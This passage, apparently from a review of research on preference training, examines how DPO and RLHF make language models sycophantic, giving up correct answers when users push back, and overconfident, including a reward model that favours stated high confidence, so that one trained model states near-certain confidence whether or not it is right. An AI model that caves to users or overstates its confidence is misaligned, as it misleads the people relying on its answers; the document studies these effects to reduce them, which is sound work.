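At β = 1, if teacher C gives an answer twice as often as teacher R, training doubles the answer's weight, whether C gives it 2% of the time or 80%. Training amplifies whatever distinguishes the better teacher from the other, so the student can show it much more strongly than the better teacher does.

The formula strictly applies only to the prompts in the data, which contain almost no pushback, so the student has to generalize the difference between its teachers to conversations with pushback. To test whether it does, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more students on the same prompts, using pairs of teachers from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 2 families. The log of the ratio of the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates. Here are some of the pairs, with each teacher's rate in brackets. Before training, the student's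 rate was 12.5%.

| Teacher for chosen answers | Teacher for rejected answers | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 21.9% |
| Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
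| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

The top and bottom rows use the same answers with the labels reversed. (The paper's main text gives 35% for the original labels, and the appendix gives 38.1%.) Reversing the labels doesn't solve the problem, because the student's overall MMLU accuracy fell from 56.3% to 39.3%. Part of that drop came from the small teacher's wordy style, which often made the student reach the reply's length limit before naming an answer letter.

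One pair in the table doesn't fit this explanation. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet choosing its answers doubled the student's rate. Teacher size could also explain the results. In most of the pairs the more sycophantic teacher is also larger, and regressing the students' rates on the log-ratio of the teachers' parameter counts gives an R² of about 0.8, at least as good as the original fit. The Olmo 2 pairs are evidence against size, because the smaller model is more sycophantic and choosing its answers produced the more sycophantic student. The choice of teachers clearly matters, but it is unclear whether the student picks up their sycophancy specifically or something else that comes with a large gap in ability.

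### Contrast and imitation

Blank and colleagues also trained Olmo's SFT model on the full preference dataset with other objectives. Six contrastive methods, which learn from both good and bad answers, all produced rates at or above DPO's 31.6%. KTO reached 33.6%, SimPO 39.2%, IPO 42.4% and ORPO 44.1%. Two versions of APO (anchored preference optimization), a relative of DPO that controls whether the probability of the chosen answers rises or falls, reached 32.4% and 44.5%. The 44.5% figure means little because about half of that version's replies contained no letter.

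Further SFT on only the chosen answers from the DPO data raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. SFT lacks the rejected answers, and with them the information about how the teachers differ.

### Why filtering fails

If a few bad examples made a model sycophantic, developers could delete them. Blank and colleagues searched the 10,000 pairs with several turns of conversation, since only those could show a model caving in to pushback. They found 11 in which a user corrected a fact. The chosen answer did not give up a correct claim in any of them, and both answers usually made the change the user had asked for.

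They then used the model's internal activations to search for harmful examples. They measured how the activations changed between the SFT and DPO versions when the user pushed back, and looked for pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers differed in the same direction. Deleting the top 30,000 pairs had reduced another unwanted behavior by 63%, but deleting 60,000 had little effect on sycophancy. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, built a better detector and got a small but statistically significant reduction in sycophancy by deleting 30,000 pairs. The text that activated this detector most was largely formatting and sentence boundaries, much as it was for a random direction.

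Selecting the most suspicious pairs worked no better than removing them. Blank and colleagues scored each pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen pairs with Olmo's settings produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random ones. The same selection did increase sycophancy with an older mixture of preference data, so the method itself can work.

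The number of pairs mattered much more than which pairs were used. With random samples of the Qwen pairs, the rate was 14.3% for 10,000 pairs, 27.3% for 50,000, 31.1% for 75,000 and 33.0% for 100,000. It rose roughly in step with how well the student learned to prefer the chosen answers. Each pair seems to contribute a little to the effect, so a filter has to delete most of the data to remove it, including what the student needs to learn useful behavior.

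### Do biased raters play a part here?

The previous section traced sycophancy to raters who prefer agreement. Blank and colleagues checked whether Olmo's preference data favored agreement too. They had a judge model, Sonnet 5, score how strongly each answer in about 260,000 pairs endorsed the user's stance, without telling it which answer had been chosen.

Agreement appeared in 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. In the 3,761 pairs where only one answer endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen 10.6% of the time. When the premise was true, the endorsing answer was chosen 87.3% of the time. The 10.6% rate corresponds to log-odds of about −2.1, so a reward model trained on these pairs should learn to penalize agreement with false claims.

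A general preference for agreement therefore doesn't explain what happened to Olmo 3. This is still consistent with Shapira and colleagues' covariance result, which holds for any reward, including the one implicit in DPO. If that reward is higher for whatever Qwen3-32B does more often than Qwen3-0.6B, it can be higher for giving in to pushback, even though no judge preferred that.

Both mechanisms could easily be present in a set of human votes on answers from many models, since one requires biased choices and the other only requires teachers that behave differently. Checking the labels for bias would detect only the first. The Olmo experiments don't show which mechanism contributes more in an assistant that learns from its users' votes.

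### Other tests find the increase at other stages

Yang and colleagues included the same two models in their stage-by-stage comparison. In their pushback test, the user disputes answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly elaborate arguments, eventually citing sources. They also reran Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, on which a score of 50% is neutral. The table lists their results below those of Blank and colleagues, all in percent.

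| Test | Model | Pretrained | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare objection | Olmo 3 7B | – | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | – | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Objection naming a wrong option | Olmo 3 7B | – | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | – | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| Objection with arguments | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Siding with the user's opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
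| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to drop a correct answer under each of the three kinds of pushback, but more likely to side with the user's opinion. Olmo 3's tendency to side with the user's opinion increased most during RLVR, which also included some preference training.

Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT establish most of a model's sycophancy. They note that Olmo 3's SFT used about 17 times as many examples as its preference training, and that the datasets with the strongest signs of sycophancy were all SFT datasets. But the number of examples is a poor guide to their effect, given how much DPO changed Olmo with far fewer. Many SFT answers also come from models that had already been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy that a student model acquires during SFT may come from those models' preference training.

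Pretrained models look very sycophantic in Yang and colleagues' pushback test, but not in all such tests. Yao and colleagues challenged 13 versions of open models, from five lineages running from base model to release, with the objection, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three pretrained models they could measure mostly kept their answers, while every later version abandoned its answers more often than its pretrained ancestor did. Among the Tülu 3 versions, the SFT model gave in most often and DPO reduced the problem, as Blank and colleagues also found. In Olmo 2, the problem grew at every stage.

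But the pretrained models did shift towards a claim that appeared in the prompt before they had answered, and they gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. Yao and colleagues therefore distinguish deference to a claim, which they attribute to pretraining, from giving in to pushback, which they attribute to post-training. That would explain much of the disagreement with older studies, since Perez and colleagues measured deference.

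*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) complicates this division. Huang and Cai examined 741 checkpoints of open models, using short moral stories such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, then compared how often the model reversed it after the user disagreed and after a neutral remark. For Olmo 3 7B, the gap between the two rates grew from 24 to 59 percentage points late in pretraining, within 2,000 steps of the point where the developers added instruction data. The post-training that produced the Instruct model then reduced the gap slightly. The same model became more sycophantic in Blank and colleagues' test, but Huang and Cai tested it on a moral verdict it had not written, and their user stated the opposite verdict.

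Post-training had a clearer effect on which stories made models give in than on how often they gave in. For Tülu 3 8B, the DPO version's responses to pressure removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting which stories would make the final model give in. Responses from another model with the same pretrained base removed only 19%. A developer who compares only average rates before and after DPO could miss that the model fails on different questions.

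### Choosing the teachers

Blank and colleagues recommend taking the chosen and rejected answers from models that are similarly sycophantic. In practice, this means having a judge choose from a large pool. The rebuilt Tülu data support this recommendation, since training on the official pairs, which a judge had picked, produced a far less sycophantic model than training on the Qwen pairs.

Matching the teachers' sycophancy rates may not be enough, however. The Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B teachers differed by less than two points, yet training on their answers doubled the student's rate. A judge also tends to choose answers from stronger models, which are often more sycophantic, and this may be why Olmo's judged pairs raised its rate from 12.5% to 21.1%. Dropping the Qwen pairs would also lose some of the skill gains, since Ettinger and colleagues combined the two kinds of pairs to improve different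 skills. Developers should therefore measure sycophancy in both the student and the teachers before settling on the data.

Another option is to keep the data and change the training. Fel and colleagues averaged the SFT model's activations over replies in which it gave in, then subtracted the average over replies in which it held firm, to get a direction that represents giving in. During DPO, they added a penalty that grows with this direction's influence on the model's preference for the chosen answer. The model can still represent sycophancy internally, but the penalty discourages it from using that representation to tell the two teachers apart. With the penalty, Olmo 3 7B stayed near the SFT version's rate of sycophancy and scored close to the DPO version on six benchmarks. Filtering the data also reduced sycophancy, but it lost some of the benefits of DPO, as a lower learning rate would.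 The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

Blank and colleagues' own student models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from two closely related pipelines. The Qwen pairs also aren't the only possible cause. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2 dropped 46.4% of its answers, more than Olmo 3 did, although its developers trained it before those pairs existed.

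Their test may also count obedience as sycophancy. Six of the 11 objections include an order to correct the answer, try again or admit a mistake, so a model that has only become better at following orders will drop more correct answers. The model must also reply with a single letter, so it can't say that it has checked the answer again and still thinks it is right.

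## What happens to the probabilities a model assigns to its answers?

Preference optimization changes the probability a model assigns to each answer, even when its usual answer stays the same. Researchers can measure these probabilities without asking the model how sure it is. On a multiple-choice question, they can read them from the tokens for the option letters. On an open question, they usually sample many answers and calculate the semantic confidence, which is the share of answers with the same meaning.

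By both measures, pretrained models tend to be well calibrated and preference-trained models tend to be overconfident. It is less clear whether preference training destroys a model's information about which answers are likely to be right, or only inflates the probabilities it assigns to them.

### Early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested pretrained models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options by letter, the largest models' probabilities closely matched how often they were right. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few example questions with answers. But when "none of the above" replaced the last option, even the largest model was biased against choosing it, and calibration got much worse.

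Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, which looked very poorly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 removed most of the calibration error. A temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 2.5, 95% confidence in one of two options becomes 76%. The same temperature worked on three different tests, so RLHF seemed to have made the probabilities too extreme without scrambling their order. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

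OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4's ECE on part of MMLU rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after. Both figures are calculated from the probabilities of all four options, which usually gives a lower ECE than using only the top answers. Both versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so a loss of knowledge doesn't explain the change. TruthfulQA scores rose a good deal after RLHF, so truthfulness improved while calibration worsened. However, OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions. OpenAI also published almost nothing about the training, so the comparison can't show whether SFT or RLHF worsened calibration.

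Few developers have published such a comparison since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the reports for nine later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and finds no calibration results in any of them. Most of the later evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working with open models.

### Why pretraining calibrates

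Pretraining does not explicitly train models to be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why they become calibrated anyway. If a model's confidence is systematically wrong, a simple adjustment would lower its loss, and training should find that adjustment.

Take all the questions on which a model has confidence c in its top answer, and suppose that this answer is right for a fraction a of them. Now add a small number τ to the log-probability of every wording of the top answer, and rescale. The average loss on these questions changes by

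log(1 − c + c · exp(τ)) − a · τ

At τ = 0, the slope of this expression is c − a, so a slightly negative τ lowers the loss if confidence c is higher than accuracy a, and a slightly positive τ lowers it if confidence is lower. If the two are equal, changing τ can't lower the loss. For a model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate, the best adjustment brings its confidence down to 60% and cuts the loss by about 0.023 per question. This reduction is small, but the same adjustment works on every such question.

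Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on its confidence, would lower the loss. They don't fully prove that pretraining finds all such adjustments, but assume that it finds the ones that are easy for the model to learn, which seems reasonable.

An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. The model writes one token at a time, and "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all begin differently. To make every version of "Paris" less likely, it has to change the probabilities of its first token, before it has settled on a wording. The theory therefore predicts good calibration on questions where the model could predict that distribution from the question alone.

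They tested this in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, with 50 sampled answers per question. Two of the datasets contained mathematics problems and two contained factual questions. Nearly all the pretrained models, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, whereas in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, larger models were better calibrated.

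The theory has an important limit, because the loss compares the model with its training text, not the world. Nakkiran and colleagues say that models could well be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA's questions about popular myths. Kadavath and colleagues' largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, though the correct answer was among the options they were given.

### What preference training rewards instead

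SFT minimizes the same kind of loss as pretraining, so calibration can survive it. DPO's loss doesn't measure how often the chosen answers are correct, so it doesn't push the model towards calibration. If one answer wins every comparison with another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their log-probabilities widens, so nothing stops training at the point where confidence equals accuracy. In RLHF, a penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and a large penalty weight β would preserve most of the starting model's calibration. But the penalty pulls the model towards that starting point even if the starting model was poorly calibrated.

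Nakkiran and colleagues compared the pretrained Mistral 7B with a version after SFT and a version after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The GPT-4 result lacks this stage-by-stage comparison, although the comparison covers only one model family and one set of preference data. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training, but it doesn't imply that the training must do harm.

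The closed-form solution for RLHF shows how training can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% of the time on a set of questions, and that answer is right on 70% of them. The reward model scores the top answer 2 points above the alternatives, perhaps because the most probable answer also sounds the most plausible. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the top answer by e², about 7.39. The odds rise from 2.33 to 17.2, so the model now gives its top answer 94.5% of the time. That answer is still right on only 70% of the questions, so the model is overconfident by 24.5 percentage points.

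Researchers call this sharpening, and it benefits users who see a single sampled answer. If each question has two possible answers, the sampled answer is right 58% of the time before training and 68% after. This improvement comes from the model giving its less likely answers less often, not from learning anything new about the questions.

Sharpening can also make a model underconfident. Suppose instead that the reward model always scores the correct answer 2 points higher. On questions where the model used to favor the wrong answer, the probability of the correct one rises from 30% to 76%. The model's top answer is now always right, but its average confidence is only 89%. Whether training produces overconfidence or underconfidence depends on how much the reward favors correct answers and how much it reinforces what the model already favored.

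### Reasoning step by step

Like preference training, step-by-step reasoning can worsen calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were calibrated on mathematics problems when they had to answer at once, but poorly calibrated when they could reason step by step. This fits the theory, since a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict its answers before it does so.

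The pretrained models became underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave it. If 60% of the samples give the right answer and the rest give various wrong ones, semantic confidence is 60%, even though the most common answer is reliably right. Chat models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder, competition-level ones.

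Nakkiran and colleagues supported this explanation with a further test on the grade-school problems. For each of five pretrained Qwen2.5 models, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers, right or wrong, directly from the question. Where the add-on predicted badly, as it did for answers that followed step-by-step reasoning, the model was also badly calibrated.

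A reasoning model that is miscalibrated after preference training may have been miscalibrated before it. To measure the effect of preference training, researchers would have to compare versions of the model from before and after the training that answer in the same style.

### Lost, or only rescaled?

AUROC can help distinguish lost information from inflated confidence, because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Suppose a calibrated model has 70% confidence on some questions and 90% on others, and training adds the same 2-point reward gap to both. Its confidence rises to 94.5% and 98.5%. Both are too high, but the more reliable answers still have the higher confidence, so AUROC stays the same.

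If only the 70% questions get the gap, their confidence rises to 94.5% while the others stay at 90%. The less reliable answers now look more certain, so AUROC falls. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because with two options it never changes the order of the scores, and with more options it usually changes it only a little.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, report both ECE and AUROC in a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same examples from seven tasks, including reading comprehension, news classification, mathematics and trivia. All the tasks have checkable answers, so the experiment tests the training methods and not the effect of chat preferences. In GRPO, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DPO used the SFT answers as its chosen answers and random wrong labels as its rejected ones, except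 in mathematics and trivia, where the rejected answers were empty strings.

For tasks with fixed labels, confidence was the probability of the model's label relative to the other labels. For mathematics and trivia, the model first wrote an answer. The prompt then asked whether it was correct, and confidence was the probability of the token "Yes" relative to "No". These are averages over the seven tasks:

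| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but ECE fell in both runs. Much of that improvement came from higher accuracy. GRPO raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and lowered ECE by 2.8, while DPO raised accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered ECE by 4.6. Only DPO lowered AUROC, and the drop was small. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't be used to measure how much harm the original training did.

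For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. The table shows average confidence and accuracy for five of the groups.

| Group | Before | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least confident) | 94% / 55% | 61% / 58% | 97% / 60% | 97% / 58% |
| 2 | 100% / 65% | 76% / 75% | 100% / 72% | 100% / 76% |
| 3 | 100% / 73% | 85% / 84% | 100% / 78% | 100% / 92% |
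| 5 | 100% / 88% | 93% / 95% | 100% / 94% | 100% / 93% |
| 10 (most confident) | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 95% |

Before this training, nine of the ten groups had an average confidence that rounds to 100%, but accuracy rose steadily with confidence across those nine groups, from 65% to nearly 100%. The model's confidence therefore still ranked its answers well, through differences that rounding hides. GRPO preserved most of that ranking. DPO made the model more accurate overall, but the ranking largely disappeared among the eight most confident groups, where accuracy lay between 92% and 96% with no steady rise.

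Evidence from a real chat model points to a bigger loss. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 12 answers per question from the pretrained Llama 2 7B and from its chat version, and used disagreement among the answers to measure uncertainty. AUROC was 0.875 for the pretrained model and 0.792 for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 0.778 and 0.681 respectively on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The paper calls AUROC "calibration", but AUROC does not measure calibration. The chat model had been through both SFT and RLHF, so either could have caused the drop.

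Part of the loss depended on how Cox and colleagues worded the questions. A chat model may confidently answer "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" but give a different answer to the paraphrase "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" When they spread the 12 samples over six paraphrases, the chat model's AUROC rose to 0.836 on TriviaQA and 0.731 on Natural Questions, closing about half the gap with the pretrained model, which hardly benefited. The chat model evidently still had some information about its own reliability that repeated samples of a single wording didn't reveal.

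Sampling can also make the loss look larger than it is. In the example with 70% and 90% confidence, a 2-point gap at β = 0.2 pushes both above 99.99%. Twelve samples would then agree on almost every question, so someone who can see only the model's answers would get an AUROC close to 0.5. The exact token probabilities would still be in the right order, so someone who can see them would lose less.

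### Repairing calibration after training

Temperature scaling is the cheapest repair. The developer picks the temperature that gives the lowest loss on questions with known answers, and leaves the model itself alone. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, found that it works well if the questions resemble those the model will face, but often fails otherwise. They measured ECE for four chat models on multiple-choice exam and science questions:

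| | Tülu 3 8B | Vicuna 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.335 |
| Temperature, fitted on similar questions | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Temperature, fitted on other data | 0.251 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.274 |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning, other data | 0.171 | 0.175 | 0.181 | 0.204 |
| CALM, other data | 0.105 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.082 |

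The sharpening example suggests why a temperature fitted on one set of questions doesn't transfer to another. With two options and a 2-point gap, a temperature of about 3.4 turns 94.5% back into 70%, but a temperature of only 1.9 turns 98.5% back into 90%. A temperature fitted on easy questions is therefore too low for hard ones.

Vicuna's developers trained it using only supervised fine-tuning, on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, although Jin and colleagues describe it as trained with RLHF. It had the lowest expected calibration error before any repair, as one would expect from the theory.

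The other two methods change the model. Calibration-aware fine-tuning, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains the model further with an objective that includes calibration. When the models were trained on general instructions and tested on exam questions, this method lowered ECE for two of the four and raised it for the other two. Four of its inventors also co-wrote the newer paper, so the test wasn't independent.

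Jin and colleagues' newer method, CALM, gives every token in the vocabulary its own temperature and its own shift up or down. Training has two levels. The lower level fits the model to correct answers, given these adjustments. The upper level chooses adjustments that spread the model's probabilities more evenly on held-out questions, and doesn't require the answers to those questions. An exact solution would require second derivatives of the loss, which take too much computation for a large language model, so CALM approximates it with ordinary gradient steps.

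CALM had the lowest ECE of these methods on three of the four models when the training and test data came from different sources. On open questions, it lowered the average semantic ECE from 0.085 to 0.067 when trained on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA. But in the multiple-choice test, a temperature fitted on similar questions did better than CALM on all four models, and CALM lowered Mistral's accuracy by 8 percentage points. Spreading probabilities more evenly helps only overconfident models. It would make the pretrained models that reason step by step even more underconfident.

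Jin and colleagues don't report AUROC, so we can't tell whether CALM makes errors easier to spot. A low ECE doesn't show that it does, because a model can get one by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

Further SFT is the only repair here with evidence that it also improves the ranking. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, it raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut ECE by almost four-fifths. For mathematics and trivia, the model was trained on its own correct answers. On the grade-school mathematics problems, SFT on the model's own solutions raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while SFT on the original solutions lowered it to 83.1%.

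Xie and colleagues also showed that the repair made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to look things up. They let the model look up documents for a trivia question whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Before SFT, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% only increased the share of questions the model looked up from 25% to 31%, since few of its confidence scores lay in between. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 70%, the model looked things up for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would have had from doing so for every question.

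The test favored SFT, since training and test questions came from the same tasks and the training included practice at judging answers. But GRPO and DPO also included this practice and didn't produce the same benefit. Xie and colleagues didn't measure win rates, so it is unknown how much of what people like about a preference-trained model would remain after the extra SFT.

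## Do models state more confidence than they should after preference training?

Most users judge how sure a chat model is from its wording or by asking it. They never see its token probabilities or a dozen sampled answers to the same question.

### Asking for a number

Early evidence favored asking models for their confidence over estimating it from samples. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five chat models on trivia questions, science exam questions and TruthfulQA. They estimated each model's semantic confidence from ten samples, and separately asked it for an answer and the probability that the answer was right. On the trivia questions, stated confidence had a lower ECE than semantic confidence for all five models. GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for semantic confidence.

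The science questions gave a more mixed result:

| ECE on science questions | Ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

In the last column, the model listed four possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers used the one it rated most probable. Considering alternatives also makes people less overconfident. Reasoning step by step before stating a probability didn't help.

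A lower ECE didn't always make the confidence more useful. On the trivia questions, the stated confidence of Claude 1 and Llama 2 was a worse guide than semantic confidence to which answers were most likely to be right. GPT-4 also still had an ECE of 0.35 on TruthfulQA when it gave one guess.

Tian and colleagues didn't compare stated confidence before and after preference training. But they found that RLHF had worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's probabilities, so stated confidence may have looked good partly because they compared it with those worsened probabilities.

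### A bonus for high confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for the effect of preference training in the reward model. They used RewardBench, which has about 3,000 prompts, each with a good and a bad answer. They added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10, made two copies of each answer, and attached a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. A reward model should give a higher reward to the high-confidence copy of a good answer and to the low-confidence copy of a bad one.

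ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, usually rated the same answer higher with a high confidence score than with a low one, by 2,884 times to 89 for good answers and 2,598 to 374 for bad ones. When the good answer had the low score and the bad answer had the high one, it rated the bad answer higher 1,754 times to 1,198. Without confidence scores, it had rated the bad answer higher only 231 times.

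A DPO model has an implicit reward, so Leng and colleagues ran the same test on a 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model trained with DPO. Its bias toward high scores was weaker. On good answers, it preferred the high score 1,780 times and the low score 1,205 times. On bad answers, the counts were 1,755 and 1,222.

The instruction to state confidence caused much of ArmoRM's bias. Without it, ArmoRM preferred the high score by a smaller margin, 1,736 cases to 1,098 on good answers and 1,510 to 1,358 on bad ones. StableLM 2 12B, another model tested, preferred low scores once the instruction was removed. Ordinary preference data contain hardly any answers that end in a confidence score, so reward models get little training on what the number means and may treat a 9 as a good grade for the answer.

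If a response gets a higher reward for including "Confidence: 10" whether or not its answer is right, RLHF teaches the model to write that in every response. But this happens only if the model states its confidence during training.

### Did training make stated confidence worse?

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO harms calibration compared with SFT, but their results for Llama 3 8B mostly don't show this. The table gives the results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, when the model answered without reasoning first. The third column shows accuracy plus ECE, which is the upper limit on average stated confidence. In an overconfident model, average stated confidence is close to that limit.

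| | Accuracy | ECE | Stated confidence, at most | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.8% | 0.208 | 92.6% | 0.59 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 93.7% | 0.58 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% | 0.51 |

Plain PPO appears to have raised stated confidence by about a point, but accuracy rose by more, so expected calibration error (ECE) fell. Across six datasets, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, plain PPO lowered Llama's ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons. It raised Mistral 7B's ECE in 8 of 12, each time by less than 0.02.

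The harm is much clearer in the last row. In that run, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, and an uncorrected reward model scored the whole reply. AUROC fell almost to chance. On grade-school mathematics problems, the trained model solved only 10% without reasoning, yet its results match those of a model that always states a confidence of 10 out of 10.

But much of the overconfidence was there before preference training. On the same mathematics problems, the SFT model got 12% right and had an ECE of 0.86, which implies a stated confidence of about 98%. Preference training can't have caused that, unless the answers the model was fine-tuned on came from models that had already been through it.

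### Three corrections

The first correction, PPO-M, changes the reward model. Leng and colleagues start with a finished reward model R and preference pairs in which one answer is clearly better. They make a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of both the chosen answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l, then train R further on

loss = −log σ( R(y_w, high) − R(y_w, low) ) − log σ( R(y_l, low) − R(y_l, high) )

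The first term rewards confidence in good answers, and the second rewards doubt about bad ones. PPO then runs as usual with the corrected reward model, and some prompts include a request to state confidence. The method uses existing preference labels, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

The correction reversed the reward model's preference for high confidence scores on bad answers. The model had favored the high score over the low one by 2,785 to 177, and afterwards it favored the low score by 1,855 to 1,127. The correction also weakened the model's justified preference for high scores on good answers, from 2,908 against 76 to 1,915 against 1,069.

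PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores:

1. The model answers and states a confidence, which the method rescales to a number s between 0 and 1.
2. The method removes the confidence from the reply, and the reward model scores what is left. Call this score r̂.
3. The method keeps a running average of recent scores, r̄, by mixing 10% of each new batch's average with 90% of the old value.
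4. The final reward is r̂ + w(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5), where w is 2 in the main experiments.

If an answer scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. For an answer one point below average, the signs are reversed.

This adjustment rewards moving stated confidence in the right direction, but not by the right amount. It is linear in the stated confidence s, so the reward is highest at 10 when the answer's expected score is above average and at 0 when it is below. A proper scoring rule would make 7 the best number to state for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, but under this adjustment 7 is not the best number for any answer. PPO-M has a similar limitation because its loss never compares a 7 with a 10.

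The running average is also an unreliable reference point. Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so a low score might mean that the answer is bad or that the reward model gives low scores to all answers to that prompt.

These are the average ECE over the six datasets, for answers without reasoning, and the Arena-Hard scores:

| | Llama 3 8B: ECE | Llama 3 8B: Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B: ECE | Mistral 7B: Arena-Hard |
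|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.43 | 10.0 | 0.40 | 9.2 |
| PPO | 0.41 | 14.6 | 0.40 | 10.5 |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 14.1 | 0.33 | 9.9 |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 13.7 | 0.35 | 11.4 |

Both methods kept most of Llama's gain in chat quality, but there was some trade-off with calibration. When Leng and colleagues raised w from 0.5 to 2 in PPO-C, Llama's ECE on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.155 to 0.046, but its Arena-Hard score also fell, from 14.7 to 13.7. Using both methods together brought Llama's average ECE back up to 0.44, probably because PPO-C removes the confidence scores that PPO-M had trained the reward model to use.

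An ECE of 0.33 is still very high. The corrections mainly lowered the models' stated confidence, and mostly did not make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Compared with plain PPO, average AUROC rose clearly only for Mistral with step-by-step reasoning, from 0.56 to about 0.60. In the other settings it changed by about 0.02 at most, and sometimes fell.

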